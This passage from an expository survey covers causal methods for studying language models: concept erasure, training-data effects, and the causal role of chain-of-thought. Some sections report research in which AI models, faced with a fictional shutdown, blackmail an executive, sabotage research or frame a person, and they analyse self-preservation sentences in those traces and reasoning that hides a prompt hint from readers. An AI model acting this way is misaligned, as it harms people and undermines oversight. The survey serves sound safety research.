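Toker and colleagues tested LEACE on the medical data with the three fine-tuned models. Its average error was 0.65, compared with 0.59 for Gemini's edits and 0.29 for the best matcher on the same models and data. Its order score was 0.46. According to their implementation notes, they fitted the erasure to the model's final layer but applied it where the text enters the model. This may have put LEACE at a disadvantage, because a concept may lie in different directions in those two places.

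Erasure requires access to the model's internals, so it cannot be used on a model available only through a company's interface. It can also estimate a narrower range of effects than an edit can. Removing a symptom has a clear meaning, but removing gender from a CV does not show what would happen if a male applicant were female. When two concepts usually occur together, the directions that reveal one may also carry information about the other. Erasure can then remove both, which brings the confounding in the texts back into the estimate. If the rest of the model can use nonlinear traces of the concept, a linear method will leave part of the effect in place.

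### How strongly the models react

Because LIBERTy contains the counterfactual texts, researchers can also use it to study the models directly. Toker and colleagues compared each model's sensitivity (the summed absolute change in the label probabilities, at most 2) with the change in the label according to the equations. For four of the seven concepts in the violence data, the results were:

| Concept changed | Effect in the equations | Qwen 2.5, fine-tuned | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
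|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department | 1.23 | 1.31 | 1.20 | 0.23 |
| Gender | 1.27 | 1.31 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Age | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Race | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.22 |

After fine-tuning, Qwen gave each concept roughly the right weight. The instructed models were never given the equations, so their differences from the first column are not errors.

Toker and colleagues conclude that proprietary models are markedly less sensitive to demographic concepts, and suggest that the developers' later training is the likely reason. The figures support this only in part. GPT-4o, the only proprietary model in the study, was more sensitive to race in the violence data than the equations are. It was also less sensitive to some non-demographic concepts, such as certificates in the CV data, where its sensitivity was 0.23 and the effect in the equations was 0.60. The study did not include a version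 of GPT-4o from before the later training, so it can't show what that training changed.

Llama's sensitivity was between 0.21 and 0.23 for all seven concepts in the violence data. A nurse's gender, department and years of experience are unlikely to affect the model's output equally. A simpler explanation is that the output changed mostly because GPT-4o had rewritten the interview. A paraphrase baseline could test this.

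### What synthetic references cannot settle

The equations in LIBERTy don't describe real job applicants. Toker and colleagues argue that they don't need to, because the benchmark tests whether a method correctly estimates a model's response to certain texts, and that response is real even if the applicants are invented. This argument is sound for the texts in the benchmark, but the method with the lowest error on them may not be the best on texts written by people.

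LIBERTy is an unusually easy test for matching. All the confounders are among seven or eight listed concepts, and classifiers identify their values with 90% to 96% accuracy. The program chooses the persona and template independently of the concepts, so writing style does not vary with gender or education except where GPT-4o introduces a difference. A company's logs may lack a confounder such as the users' experience, and LIBERTy can't show how much accuracy matching would lose without it.

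The references are exact only if GPT-4o's writing habits count as part of the effect. In one published pair, an applicant's socioeconomic status changes from low to medium and nothing else on the list changes, but in the new CV the applicant has also taken opportunities to lead teams. A model that reacts to this leadership claim will appear to react to socioeconomic status. In another pair, the patient no longer has general weakness, but in the new post the patient now finds it hard to keep up with the energy of a niece and nephew. Thirteen annotators rated the pairs' plausibility as counterfactuals at an average of 4.44 out of 5, so they evidently did not consider such additions serious.

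A company that wants to know whether matching or editing works better on its own questions could build a small reference set from them. At CEBaB's rates, 500 human edits would cost $125, and having five people check each edit for unintended changes would add about $88 in total. Running the model on the original and edited versions would give reference effects for the text and model the company uses.

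## Estimating the effect of training data

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model answers a question correctly because its training data repeat the fact often. The direct test is to remove some of the repetitions and redo the *pretraining*, the long first stage of training in which a model learns to predict text from a large collection. The practical argument for adjustment is strongest here, because adjustment needs only the existing model and its data.

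### Word counts as a cause of answers

In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) chose adjustment because they considered retraining highly impractical. They gave BERT and related models, which fill in missing words, prompts such as "Barack Obama was born in ___". A model might name the city that occurs most often with Obama in its training data, regardless of the rest of the sentence. In their example, this gives the wrong answer, Chicago.

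They drew a causal graph by hand and revised it until they agreed on it. In the graph, facts about the world influence how often a subject and an object occur together. The facts, these counts and the available wordings determine which sentences people write, and the sentences make up the training data. From the graph they derived a backdoor formula for each of three hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Treatment | Adjusted for | Effect in BERT-base (points) | Range over 32 models |
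|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The completed sentence occurs in the training data | Wording, fact, subject–object count | 2.95 | 2.95 to 6.32 |
| Pattern–object | The object is the most frequent one with this wording | Whether the completed sentence occurs | 12.42 | 3.10 to 16.62 |
| Subject–object | The object is the most frequent one with this subject | Subject–object count, in five bins | 18.54 | 5.83 to 19.81 |

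For the 25 versions of BERT that differ only in their random seeds, the ranges use the average effect. On the subject–object hypothesis, these models had a mean effect of 17.83 points and a standard deviation of only 0.58. The lowest subject–object effect and the highest pattern–object effect both come from a RoBERTa model that the researchers trained themselves.

To compute the subject–object effect, Elazar and colleagues matched each subject's most frequent object with its second most frequent. Safari appears with Apple in 269 sentences and with Google in 256, so for the prompt "Safari is a product of ___", Apple is the treated case and Google the control. The outcome is 1 if the model answers with that case's object and 0 otherwise. Both cases have the same prompt, so the model gives one answer for both. Apart from the weighting across bins, the effect is how much more often the model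 names the most frequent object than the second most frequent. Elazar and colleagues interpret this as the share of BERT-base's predictions that are based on the most frequent object, but a difference between two shares doesn't show how the model arrived at any particular answer.

### The right answer as a confounder

France is the country most often mentioned with Paris, in 31,535 sentences, partly because Paris is its capital. The same fact leads people to write sentences that state it, and a model could learn the fact from those sentences without relying on the overall count:

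most frequent object ← counts ← fact → sentences stating the fact → model → answer

Even adjusting for the pair's exact count would not fully block this path, because the treatment also depends on other counts that the facts influence. Whether France comes first depends partly on how often Paris occurs with Germany, Italy and every other candidate. The bins are also coarse. The top bin includes every count above 1,000, so Paris and Germany, which share 3,042 sentences, are in the same bin as Paris and France. Within that bin, the most frequent object is still more likely to be the right answer.

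The resulting bias could be large. If the most frequent object is the right answer for 80% of subjects and the second most frequent is right for 10%, this comparison would give an effect of 70 points for a model that has learned every fact and never uses raw counts.

Elazar and colleagues tried to prevent this by writing 194 prompts with altered relations, such as "X acquired Y" in place of "X worked for Y". The altered prompt takes the same type of answer as the original, but the correct answer is unlikely to be the same. They also ran the analysis on an imaginary model that always gives the correct object, and the subject–object effect was only 0.23 points. One passage of the paper limits the comparison to altered prompts and another includes ordinary ones, but an effect this close to zero suggests that ordinary prompts had little weight. Correct answers alone therefore can't explain the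 18.54 points.

A model that has learned a fact could still answer an altered prompt wrongly because it processes the prompt incorrectly. For example, some of the altered prompts are negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of ___". A model that has learned the capital but doesn't account for the "not" will answer "France", even if its answer doesn't depend on how often the two names occur together. The adjusted estimate can't distinguish this mistake from reliance on co-occurrence. Either could explain why the effect was largest for relations such as manufacturer (57.73 points) and capital (57.64), and almost zero for occupation (0.01).

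Adjustment can also fail for lack of overlap. The counts of all the objects that occur with Paris determine which object comes first, so an analyst who adjusted for all these counts would have no treated and untreated cases to compare. Adjusting only for the pair's own bin restores overlap but leaves out the competing counts, which are part of the confounding.

The intervention that the estimate describes is also unclear. To make Germany the most frequent object for Paris while leaving France's count alone, someone would have to add more than 28,000 sentences that mention Paris and Germany. The content of those sentences, as well as their number, could affect the answer.

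The exact-match comparison has a similar problem. A given fact in a given wording either occurs in the training data or does not, so fixing both leaves nothing to compare. The matching instead kept the fact and changed the wording, for example from "Edmonton is the capital city of Alberta" to "Alberta, which has the capital city Edmonton". The wording that people actually use may be easier to complete. The imaginary perfect model gives the right object whether or not the sentence occurs, so it should also score zero on this test, but it scored 1.62, more than half of BERT-base's effect.

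Untrained models with random weights had subject–object effects within half a point of zero. Their pattern–object effects ranged from −3.52 to 3.58, so the 3.10-point effect for the smallest ALBERT model could be noise. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that ignorability is a strong and untestable assumption and leave sensitivity analysis to future work.

### Changing the data and training again

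A year earlier, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) had retrained BERT to study word counts in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*. BERT had to choose the verb form, such as "add" or "adds", that agrees with the subject. They began with existing data, in which BERT chose the wrong form in grammatical but meaningless sentences 2.2% of the time when the right form was at least 16 times as frequent as the other, and 62.5% of the time when the wrong form was at least 16 times as frequent. But verb forms that are frequent relative to their competitor also tend to be frequent in absolute terms, so they couldn't tell from these data which kind of frequency mattered.

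To separate the effects of absolute and relative frequency, Wei and colleagues removed every sentence containing any of 60 verbs from the training data and put back a chosen number. In the training data for nine models, both forms of each verb occurred equally often, from once to 10,000 times. For another 16 models, one form occurred 100 or 1,000 times and the other anywhere from once to 10,000 times. Errors fell as both forms became more frequent together, but rose when only the competing form became more frequent. Both absolute and relative frequency therefore affect the error rate.

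These changes affected less than 1% of the training text, and accuracy at filling in missing words was almost the same with the rarest and the most frequent verbs (59.91% and 59.96%). Differences in the models' general quality are therefore unlikely to explain the result. The experiment required 25 pretraining runs on 2.3 billion tokens of Wikipedia text, though BERT-base has only about 110 million parameters.

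Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, report a correlation and a retraining experiment on facts. For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of questions with 10 such documents and more than 55% of questions with 10,000. The count is a rough measure of how often the data state a fact. Of 300 documents the researchers read, 60% contained at least some relevant information and 33% contained enough to answer the question.

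Questions about rare facts might also be harder for other reasons. Kandpal and colleagues found evidence against this, since people were most accurate on the questions with the fewest documents. But those people could see a passage with the necessary background, so their accuracy reflects how hard it is to find an answer in a text, which may differ from how hard it is to learn it.

The retraining experiment is stronger evidence. The researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of web pages. They then drew 100 questions from each range of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), deleted all the documents relevant to those questions, and trained a second model on the rest. This removed about 30% of C4, so training both models took about 1.7 times the computation of training the first alone. The second model did much worse than the first on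 questions that had lost many documents. Both models did poorly on questions that had lost only a few.

The second model also had 30% fewer training steps. Kandpal and colleagues respond by looking only at questions whose documents they had removed, but shorter training could lower accuracy on those questions too. The loss would be most visible where the first model had done well, which is the pattern they found. Training a third model on C4 with a random 30% removed would measure the effect of shorter training. They describe the overall loss in performance as slight, so shorter training probably explains only a small part of the drop. The experiment also compares having all the relevant documents with having none, so it doesn't show how much accuracy would change if the number of relevant documents rose from 10 to 10,000.

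### The effect of one document

Deleting a single document requires a different design. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, measure how much a model's ability to predict a document depends on having trained on it:

mem(x) = E[accuracy on x | x in the training set] − E[accuracy on x | x not in the training set]

Zhang and colleagues estimated the effect of individual training documents by training 400 models with 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents. Any given document is in the training set of about 100 models and missing from about 300, and comparing the two groups gives an estimate of its effect. The same 400 models can be used for every document, whereas training two models that differ in one document would require a new pair for each document. With only one pair, random variation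 between training runs would also obscure the document's effect. Because the documents are selected at random, the comparison needs no causal graph.

This still takes a lot of computation. Each model made 60 passes through its quarter of the data, so training all 400 took the equivalent of 400 × 0.25 × 60 = 6,000 passes through the whole collection. The researchers did this for three collections. Fewer models might have been enough, since document rankings from separate groups of 96 models already agreed closely.

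Among documents with near-duplicates, memorization fell as the number of near-duplicates rose, with a correlation of −0.39. Removing one copy of a common text has little effect because the model still learns from the others. A text that a model can recite because it occurs a thousand times may therefore have a memorization score near zero. This is consistent with the result on trivia questions because the researchers removed all the relevant documents at once in that experiment.

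An effect can also disappear before training ends. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) measured the effect of one 194-token passage by comparing pairs of training runs with the same random seed, using eight seeds in each of four conditions. It tracked the difference in loss (prediction error) at 26 points from the insertion of the passage to the final step. The effect had decayed by the final step, so someone who tested only the finished model could have concluded that the passage never had an effect.

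### Ten experiments in one run

Most changes to training data affect only a small part of it, so one training run can contain several experiments. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens and ran ten experiments at once, which together modified 1.8% of the data. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the run took about 6 × 1.5 × 10⁹ × 2.1 × 10¹¹ ≈ 1.9 × 10²¹ operations, and ten separate runs would have taken ten times as many.

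In one experiment, researchers added benchmark questions with their answers to the training data. Repeating them four times inflated the model's accuracy on those questions by about 1 percentage point, and repeating them 144 times inflated it by 19 points. In another experiment, the training program measured every 1,000 steps how well the model had learned facts about fictional entities, then adjusted how often those facts appeared. This kept learning close to a target, but it made each fact's frequency depend on the model's earlier performance. Comparing frequent facts with rare ones there would therefore reintroduce confounding.

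The main additional assumption is that the experiments do not interfere with one another. Training on mathematics problems, for example, might change how well the model answers questions in another experiment. Bordt and Pawelczyk tested for such interactions by continuing to train an intermediate version of a model on the experimental data, which takes less computation than pretraining. They found negligible interactions. They also reproduced the main findings of five earlier studies, which would have been unlikely if interference had been severe.

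The same approach could settle the question about Paris and France. A researcher could invent 1,000 people and write a few sentences stating where each was born. For a random half of them, the researcher would also add many sentences to the training data that mention the person together with another city but say nothing about birth. If the model named that other city as the birthplace more often for this half, co-occurrence would have to be the cause, because the researcher assigned the extra sentences at random. All 1,000 people would share one training run, though, so the researcher would need a second run to see how much the effect varies between runs.

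### Comparing trends during training

Some developers publish not only a finished model but also versions saved during training and the order in which the model processed its data. This allows a design called *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in a treated group with the change in an untreated one over the same period. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) apply it to memorization in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*:

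Effect = [Y_after(batch) − Y_before(batch)] − [Y_after(held-out) − Y_before(held-out)]

Y is the model's average log-probability for a set of texts, measured before and after it trains on the batch. The held-out texts are never in the training data. Suppose the average rises from −2,100 to −2,060 for the batch and from −2,120 to −2,090 for the held-out texts. The effect is 40 − 30 = 10. Comparing the two groups only after training would give 30, but 20 of that difference existed before the model trained on the batch.

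The design assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that the model would have improved equally on both groups if it had trained on neither. It also assumes that a batch has no effect before the model trains on it. Randomly shuffling the data makes parallel trends plausible, even if the held-out texts are harder on average. But the assumption can fail if developers remove duplicates from the training data and not from the held-out texts. Training on a copy of a held-out text would then improve the model on that text, and the estimate of memorization would be too low.

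Lesci and colleagues used eight public Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, without training any of their own. They evaluated 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones at 96 points in training. Larger models memorized more and for longer. By the end of the first pass through the data, the models had forgotten many of the earlier batches, and memorization was strongest for the last ones.

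The estimates by Lesci and colleagues describe the particular model under study, but they apply only to groups of texts. Zhang and colleagues instead average over many models with the same architecture. Pythia's developers saved a version of the model every 1,000 steps, so Lesci and colleagues had to treat all the text in each interval as if the model had processed it at the same time.

### Comparing cases on either side of a cutoff

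*Regression discontinuity* is useful when a fixed cutoff determines which cases receive the treatment. Cases just above and just below the cutoff should be nearly alike, so a sudden jump in the outcome there is evidence of an effect. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to study how the division of training text into tokens affects a model. The model processes "hello" as one token if the word is in its vocabulary, and otherwise as two, perhaps "he" and "llo".

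Comparing words inside the vocabulary with words outside it would be misleading, because the common method for building vocabularies selects frequent combinations of letters. The method adds tokens one at a time and stops at a size that the developer has set beforehand, such as 32,000. If it continued, it would also give a ranking of the tokens that just missed the cutoff. Lesci and colleagues fit

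E[Y | rank k] = f(k) + ψ · W

where Y is the average log-probability of the characters, f is a smooth trend (here a straight line), and W is 1 for tokens in the vocabulary and 0 for the rest. The jump at the cutoff is ψ.

This assumes that the outcome would change smoothly across the cutoff if the vocabulary did not end there. A narrow window contains few tokens, but a wide one makes the result depend more on choosing the right f. The estimates were unstable with fewer than 500 tokens in the window and became stable with at least 1,000 on each side.

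In a model with 57 million parameters, the average log-probability was −7.72 for tokens just inside the vocabulary and −10.60 for those just outside it. The difference of 2.88 means that being in the vocabulary made a token's characters about 17 times as probable. This result applies only to tokens near the cutoff, but the trend was almost flat, which is some reason to extend it to tokens further away. The method could in principle avoid retraining, but developers seldom publish which tokens would have entered the vocabulary next, so Lesci and colleagues had to train their own models.

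A developer who keeps only web pages above a certain quality score could use the same design. If the model predicts pages just above the cutoff much better than pages just below it, training on those pages probably caused the difference.

### Documents about how an AI should behave

Recent experiments use retraining to study broader behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about AI systems. Adding synthetic documents about misbehaving AI increased misaligned behaviour, and adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced it from 45% to 9%. The effects weakened but persisted after post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant.

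In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) mostly intervened after pretraining, by fine-tuning Anthropic's Claude models or their base models on additional text. They tested the models in fictional situations where the AI could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime.

The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in similar situations. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also gave ethical reasons for the refusal, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens brought it to about 1%. They got the same improvement with just 3 million tokens of a different kind of data, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice.

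These datasets differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which difference made the advice so effective. A narrower test left out the last step in producing the advice data, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour rose to 19%. The questions were the same, so the difference must be due to the rewritten answers.

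Another experiment added documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The comparison models in the story experiments skipped the document stage, so part of the change could come from training on more text of any kind. An equal amount of neutral fiction would be a better control, just as a paraphrase is for an edited prompt. Kutasov and colleagues say that any stories portraying AI as kind and ethical might be enough.

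### From small models and fine-tuning to full pretraining

Researchers usually run these experiments on small models or by fine-tuning because full pretraining of a large model costs too much. The direction of an effect may carry over even if its size does not. Lesci and colleagues found that including a token in the vocabulary had an effect in the same direction at every model size they tested, but the effect fell from 2.88 (17 times as probable) in the smallest model to about 1 (2.7 times) in a model with 850 million parameters. The effect differed little between the models with 340 million and 850 million parameters, so it may not continue to shrink.

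Results from a small model are sometimes wrong for larger ones. The Pythia model with 70 million parameters showed no lasting memorization, while the larger ones did. Someone who had tested only the smallest model would have concluded that individual texts have no lasting effect. The pattern of memorization in the model with 410 million parameters, however, predicted the pattern in the 12-billion-parameter model well. Lesci and colleagues note that training was unstable for the two smallest Pythia models, so their failure to predict the larger models may be specific to this family. A developer could test three or four sizes and check whether the effect follows a steady trend before extrapolating to a larger model.

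Fine-tuning raises a different problem, because it comes after pretraining. The memorization results suggest that models retain more of what they process late in training, and Bordt and Pawelczyk found that artificial marks in the training data were easier to detect in the model when they appeared later in training. The same documents would therefore probably have a weaker effect in the middle of pretraining, where they would also make up a much smaller share of the data. The 3 million tokens of advice would be about 0.0014% of the 210 billion tokens in the run with ten experiments.

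Later training can weaken an effect or leave it intact. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, post-training weakened the documents' effects. When Kutasov and colleagues further trained a smaller Claude model with reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses, the benefits of the constitution documents persisted. The two studies used different models, documents and later training, so we can't tell which of these caused the different results.

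Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence on how their methods scale. Anthropic has applied the techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5 and observed improvements, but it also changed other parts of the training, so those improvements can't show how much the documents contributed.

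## Estimating the effect of a model's reasoning on its answer

A developer who pays for every token may want to know whether longer reasoning makes a model's answers more accurate. Someone who reads a model's reasoning to catch dangerous plans needs to know whether that reasoning affects what the model does. In both cases, the treatment is a feature of the written reasoning and the outcome is a property of the answer.

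### The graph of question, reasoning and answer

The causal graph has two paths from the question to the answer:

question → reasoning → answer

question → answer

The direct arrow from the question to the answer is there because the question is still part of the input when the model produces its answer. A model could work out the answer from the question alone and write reasoning that has no effect on the answer. Without the direct arrow, the question would affect the answer only through the reasoning, and the reasoning could serve as a front-door variable, which can be used to identify an effect despite hidden confounding.

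The question confounds the reasoning's effect, but a researcher can hold it fixed by running the same question many times. Which reasoning r follows a given question x then depends only on the random draw, so

P(y | x, do(R = r)) = P(y | x, R = r)

Inserting a complete piece of reasoning into the model's input therefore gives the same answer probabilities as when the model writes that reasoning itself. The equation doesn't extend to single features of the reasoning, such as its length. Longer reasoning also contains different steps, so length is a compound treatment.

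### Testing the arrows

In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested the arrow from reasoning to answer and the direct arrow from question to answer. They used five ordinary models and five reasoning models, which write a long stretch of thinking and then a shorter explanation before the answer. To test the first arrow, they kept the question and replaced the reasoning with random reasoning. To test the direct arrow, they kept the reasoning and added a false hint to the question ("I think the answer is..."). They counted an arrow as present if accuracy fell significantly.

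In the pattern they consider ideal, the reasoning affects the answer and the hint doesn't. With 30 combinations of model and task in each group, reasoning models showed this pattern in 63% and ordinary models in 30%. The three reasoning models trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning showed it on half of their tasks. The other two, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, were trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and they showed it on five tasks out of six.

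The results also depend on the task. Random reasoning cut GPT-4's accuracy on three-digit multiplication from 82% to 4% but left its accuracy on nine-digit addition above 99%. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the same addition problems fell from nearly 100% to 28%.

Sorting models by statistical significance can mislead, because significance depends on the number of questions. Fu and colleagues recorded no arrow for GPT-4, which lost 7.1% of its accuracy on a logic test with 204 questions, but recorded one for DeepSeek-R1, which lost 8.3% on another test with 600 questions. The hint is also a narrow test of the direct arrow, since a model that ignores a false hint may still work out the answer directly from the rest of the question.

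In an experiment on reasoning models, the thinking was randomised while the explanation was kept fixed. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on multiplication fell only from 99.0% to 98.8%. But the explanation is a mediator, so this measures only the direct effect of the thinking. The thinking may also have affected the answer by determining the content of the explanation.

In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced a driving model's entire reasoning with incorrect reasoning and left the camera images unchanged. The model's F1 score for navigation (a measure that combines precision and recall) fell from 72% to 12%. The reasoning clearly affects the decision, but the model may not need it, because wrong reasoning can mislead a model that would have decided well with none. Models that decided first and explained afterwards, so that the explanation could not affect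 the decision, performed better than models that reasoned first, but they had also been trained differently.

### Length and correctness

Question difficulty confounds a plain comparison of long and short reasoning. It can even reverse the sign of the effect, as these invented numbers show:

| | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 80 runs, 90% correct | 20 runs, 95% correct |
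| Hard questions | 20 runs, 40% correct | 80 runs, 45% correct |
| All questions | 100 runs, 80% correct | 100 runs, 55% correct |

Long reasoning is 5 points more accurate at each level of difficulty but 25 points less accurate overall.

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, removed this confounding by comparing runs of the same question. They ran each of ten models 16 times on each of 300 maths questions and 198 science questions. For each run, they measured the length of the reasoning, the share of its text spent reviewing earlier steps, and the share of its steps in branches that the model later abandoned. They then subtracted each question's average from these measures and from correctness, and correlated each adjusted measure with adjusted correctness.

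Among traces for the same question, shorter ones were more often correct for most models. Less reviewing also correlated with higher accuracy for most models, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite on maths. A smaller share of failed steps correlated with higher accuracy for all ten models on both sets of questions. The correlations were clearest on hard maths questions, while some DeepSeek models did better with longer reasoning on easy ones.

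Comparing runs of the same question removes the confounding from its difficulty, but not all confounding. If a model misreads the question in its first sentence, it may write more, abandon more attempts and still get the answer wrong. The length would then be correlated with the error without causing it. Temperature is another possible confounder, since the traces for most models came from four temperature settings. A higher temperature could make the reasoning both more rambling and less accurate.

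Feng and colleagues followed up with two experiments that they describe as causal. In one, they sampled 64 traces per question and kept the answer from the trace with the smallest share of failed steps. On 30 competition problems, this raised accuracy by roughly 5–13% over choosing a trace at random. Choosing by length or by the amount of reviewing in the trace helped less. But choosing among finished traces doesn't change them, so it can raise accuracy whenever a feature predicts correctness, even if the feature has no effect on correctness.

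The other experiment did change the reasoning. They took 80 incorrect traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from GPT-oss-120B, cut each one off at the end of a failed branch, and had the model continue eight times. They compared this with continuing from just before the branch, and with replacing the branch by a short summary:

| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
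| DeepSeek-R1, first failed branch | 20.9% correct | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B, first failed branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-oss-120B, last failed branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

The deletions agree in direction with the correlation for failed steps. They are weaker evidence about length, because deleting a branch changes both its content and the length of the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, replacing the failed branch with a summary kept most of the benefit of deleting it, so the harm came mainly from something in the full text that the summary left out. But for the first failed branch in GPT-oss-120B, using a summary removed most of the benefit.

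Part of the gain may also come from how Feng and colleagues chose the traces. Every trace had ended in a wrong answer, so its text was more likely than usual to have misled the model. Restarting from an earlier point could raise accuracy even if the deleted text had been an ordinary step. Deleting equally long passages that contain no failed branch would measure this effect. The result also applies only to traces that ended in a wrong answer. In a correct trace, a failed attempt may help by ruling something out.

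### Four ways to intervene on a step

A researcher can delete a reasoning step, replace it, have the model write it again, or change the model's internal activations at that position. If the researcher deletes or replaces a step but keeps the later ones, those may still contain the original step's result, and the experiment measures a direct effect. If the model rewrites the later steps, they can change too, and the experiment measures the total effect.

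Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, tested five models on maths problems by changing one reasoning step at a time and keeping the later steps. They deleted the step, replaced it with filler ("Let me think..."), paraphrased it, or replaced its activations with their average over other contexts. In the vast majority of cases, none of these changes meaningfully affected whether the model reached the correct answer.

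von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, had the model write the later steps again. They made seven kinds of change at five points in each trace, including a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact and a paragraph from Wikipedia. Nine models then continued each altered trace eight times. The problems were ones that all nine had solved before, and in most cases the majority of the continuations still reached the correct answer.

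The models often recovered by expressing doubt. After a paragraph about slavery appeared in the middle of an algebra problem, one model wrote "Wait, hold on" and returned to the problem. Recovery also made the reasoning longer, by more than 50% on average in every model when the inserted text was a Wikipedia paragraph. Measuring only the final answer would not capture this effect.

Of the edits to the reasoning, paraphrasing lowered accuracy most consistently, though it was meant to preserve the content. About 15% of sentences in unaltered reasoning expressed doubt, compared with 7% in the paraphrases and 8% in the text the models wrote afterward. This drop in expressed doubt may explain the lower accuracy, but the comparison with the other edits is uneven because paraphrasing rewrote all the reasoning up to the chosen point, while the others changed only the latest step.

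In a further test, one model continued another's altered trace. A model with 1.5 billion parameters gave mostly correct answers on 65% of problems when it continued its own reasoning and on 67% when it continued that of the much stronger QwQ-32B. QwQ-32B reached 97% when it continued the small model's reasoning. The ability of the model that continued the trace therefore mattered far more than which model had written the opening.

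### Resampling from a chosen point

The model might never have written an inserted sentence at that point itself. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Thought Branches* by resampling. They cut the reasoning off just before a sentence and let the model continue many times. The text before the cut is the same in every run, so random sampling determines which sentence comes next, much as a coin flip determines which version of a prompt the model receives.

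One study used a fictional scenario in which an AI system learns that an executive plans to shut it down and that the executive is having an affair. For each of four open models, the study took 20 reasoning traces that led to blackmail and resampled the continuation 100 times at each sentence. It measured a sentence's effect as the KL divergence between the distribution of outcomes after that sentence and the distribution after a replacement with a different meaning. The outcomes ranged from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

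A model may write the same idea again a few sentences later, which hides the effect of removing it. Macar and colleagues therefore define a sentence's *resilience* as the number of rounds its content survives:

1. Resample from the position of the sentence.
2. Find the sentence in the new text that is closest to it in meaning.
3. If the similarity is above a threshold, add one to the score and resample from there.
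4. Stop when the new text contains no close match.

Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience of any category, at about one to four rounds. When their content was absent from the rest of the trace, the outcomes shifted by a KL divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003, or roughly 2 to 4 percentage points for a yes-or-no outcome near 50%. Sentences that formulated a plan had larger effects.

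To measure the effect of an idea's complete absence, the researchers kept only the runs in which it never reappeared. Selecting runs by something that happens after the treatment can bias the comparison between these categories. A run that never mentions a plan for blackmail is unlikely to end in blackmail, whatever the effect of the original sentence. The selection could therefore exaggerate the importance of planning, but it is harder to see how it would hide a large effect of self-preservation.

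Inserting self-preservation sentences also had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail. Macar and colleagues don't conclude from this that self-preservation plays no part in the models' behaviour. The emails about the shutdown are still in the prompt, and they can affect the decision even if no sentence in the reasoning states the motive.

They also compared resampling with ordinary edits. They tried to deter blackmail or whistleblowing by adding a sentence that expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern or suggested an alternative. Handwritten sentences, sentences from other models and sentences from the same model in other contexts had small and unstable effects. Sentences the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated the behaviour completely.

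In the blackmail scenario, the model continued as if nothing had happened after 24–28% of the ordinary insertions and 11% of the resampled ones. The resampled sentences may also have had more relevant content. One handwritten insertion was "Actually, I'm not sure about this", while a resampled one, "However, that's speculative", responded to a particular plan. On maths problems, by contrast, 9% of handwritten insertions and 32% of resampled ones had no immediate effect.

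Resampling also separates a sentence's effect from its correlation with the answer. When Macar and colleagues had a model screen CVs, the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time, but its effect was tiny because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision.

Reasoning can also carry the effect of an input that it doesn't mention. In another experiment, a prompt claimed that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer. The researchers chose 40 questions on which this hint worked, and for each one a trace that led to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then moved the opening of each trace to a prompt without the hint, so that the hint could affect the answer only through the moved text. The more of the trace they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. Any reasoning that leads to that answer would produce some of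 this increase, so a useful control would be to repeat the test with traces that reached the same wrong answer when the prompt had no hint.

### Placebo changes to activations

Activations are the numbers that a model computes for each token in each of its layers. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, replaced the activations at the reasoning tokens with activations from a run without reasoning, one layer at a time. If this makes the reference answer less probable, the model may have been using the reasoning, or the change may simply have disrupted its computation. They therefore made a placebo change to the same number of random tokens outside the reasoning. With D for the fall in the answer's log-probability, their index for each layer is

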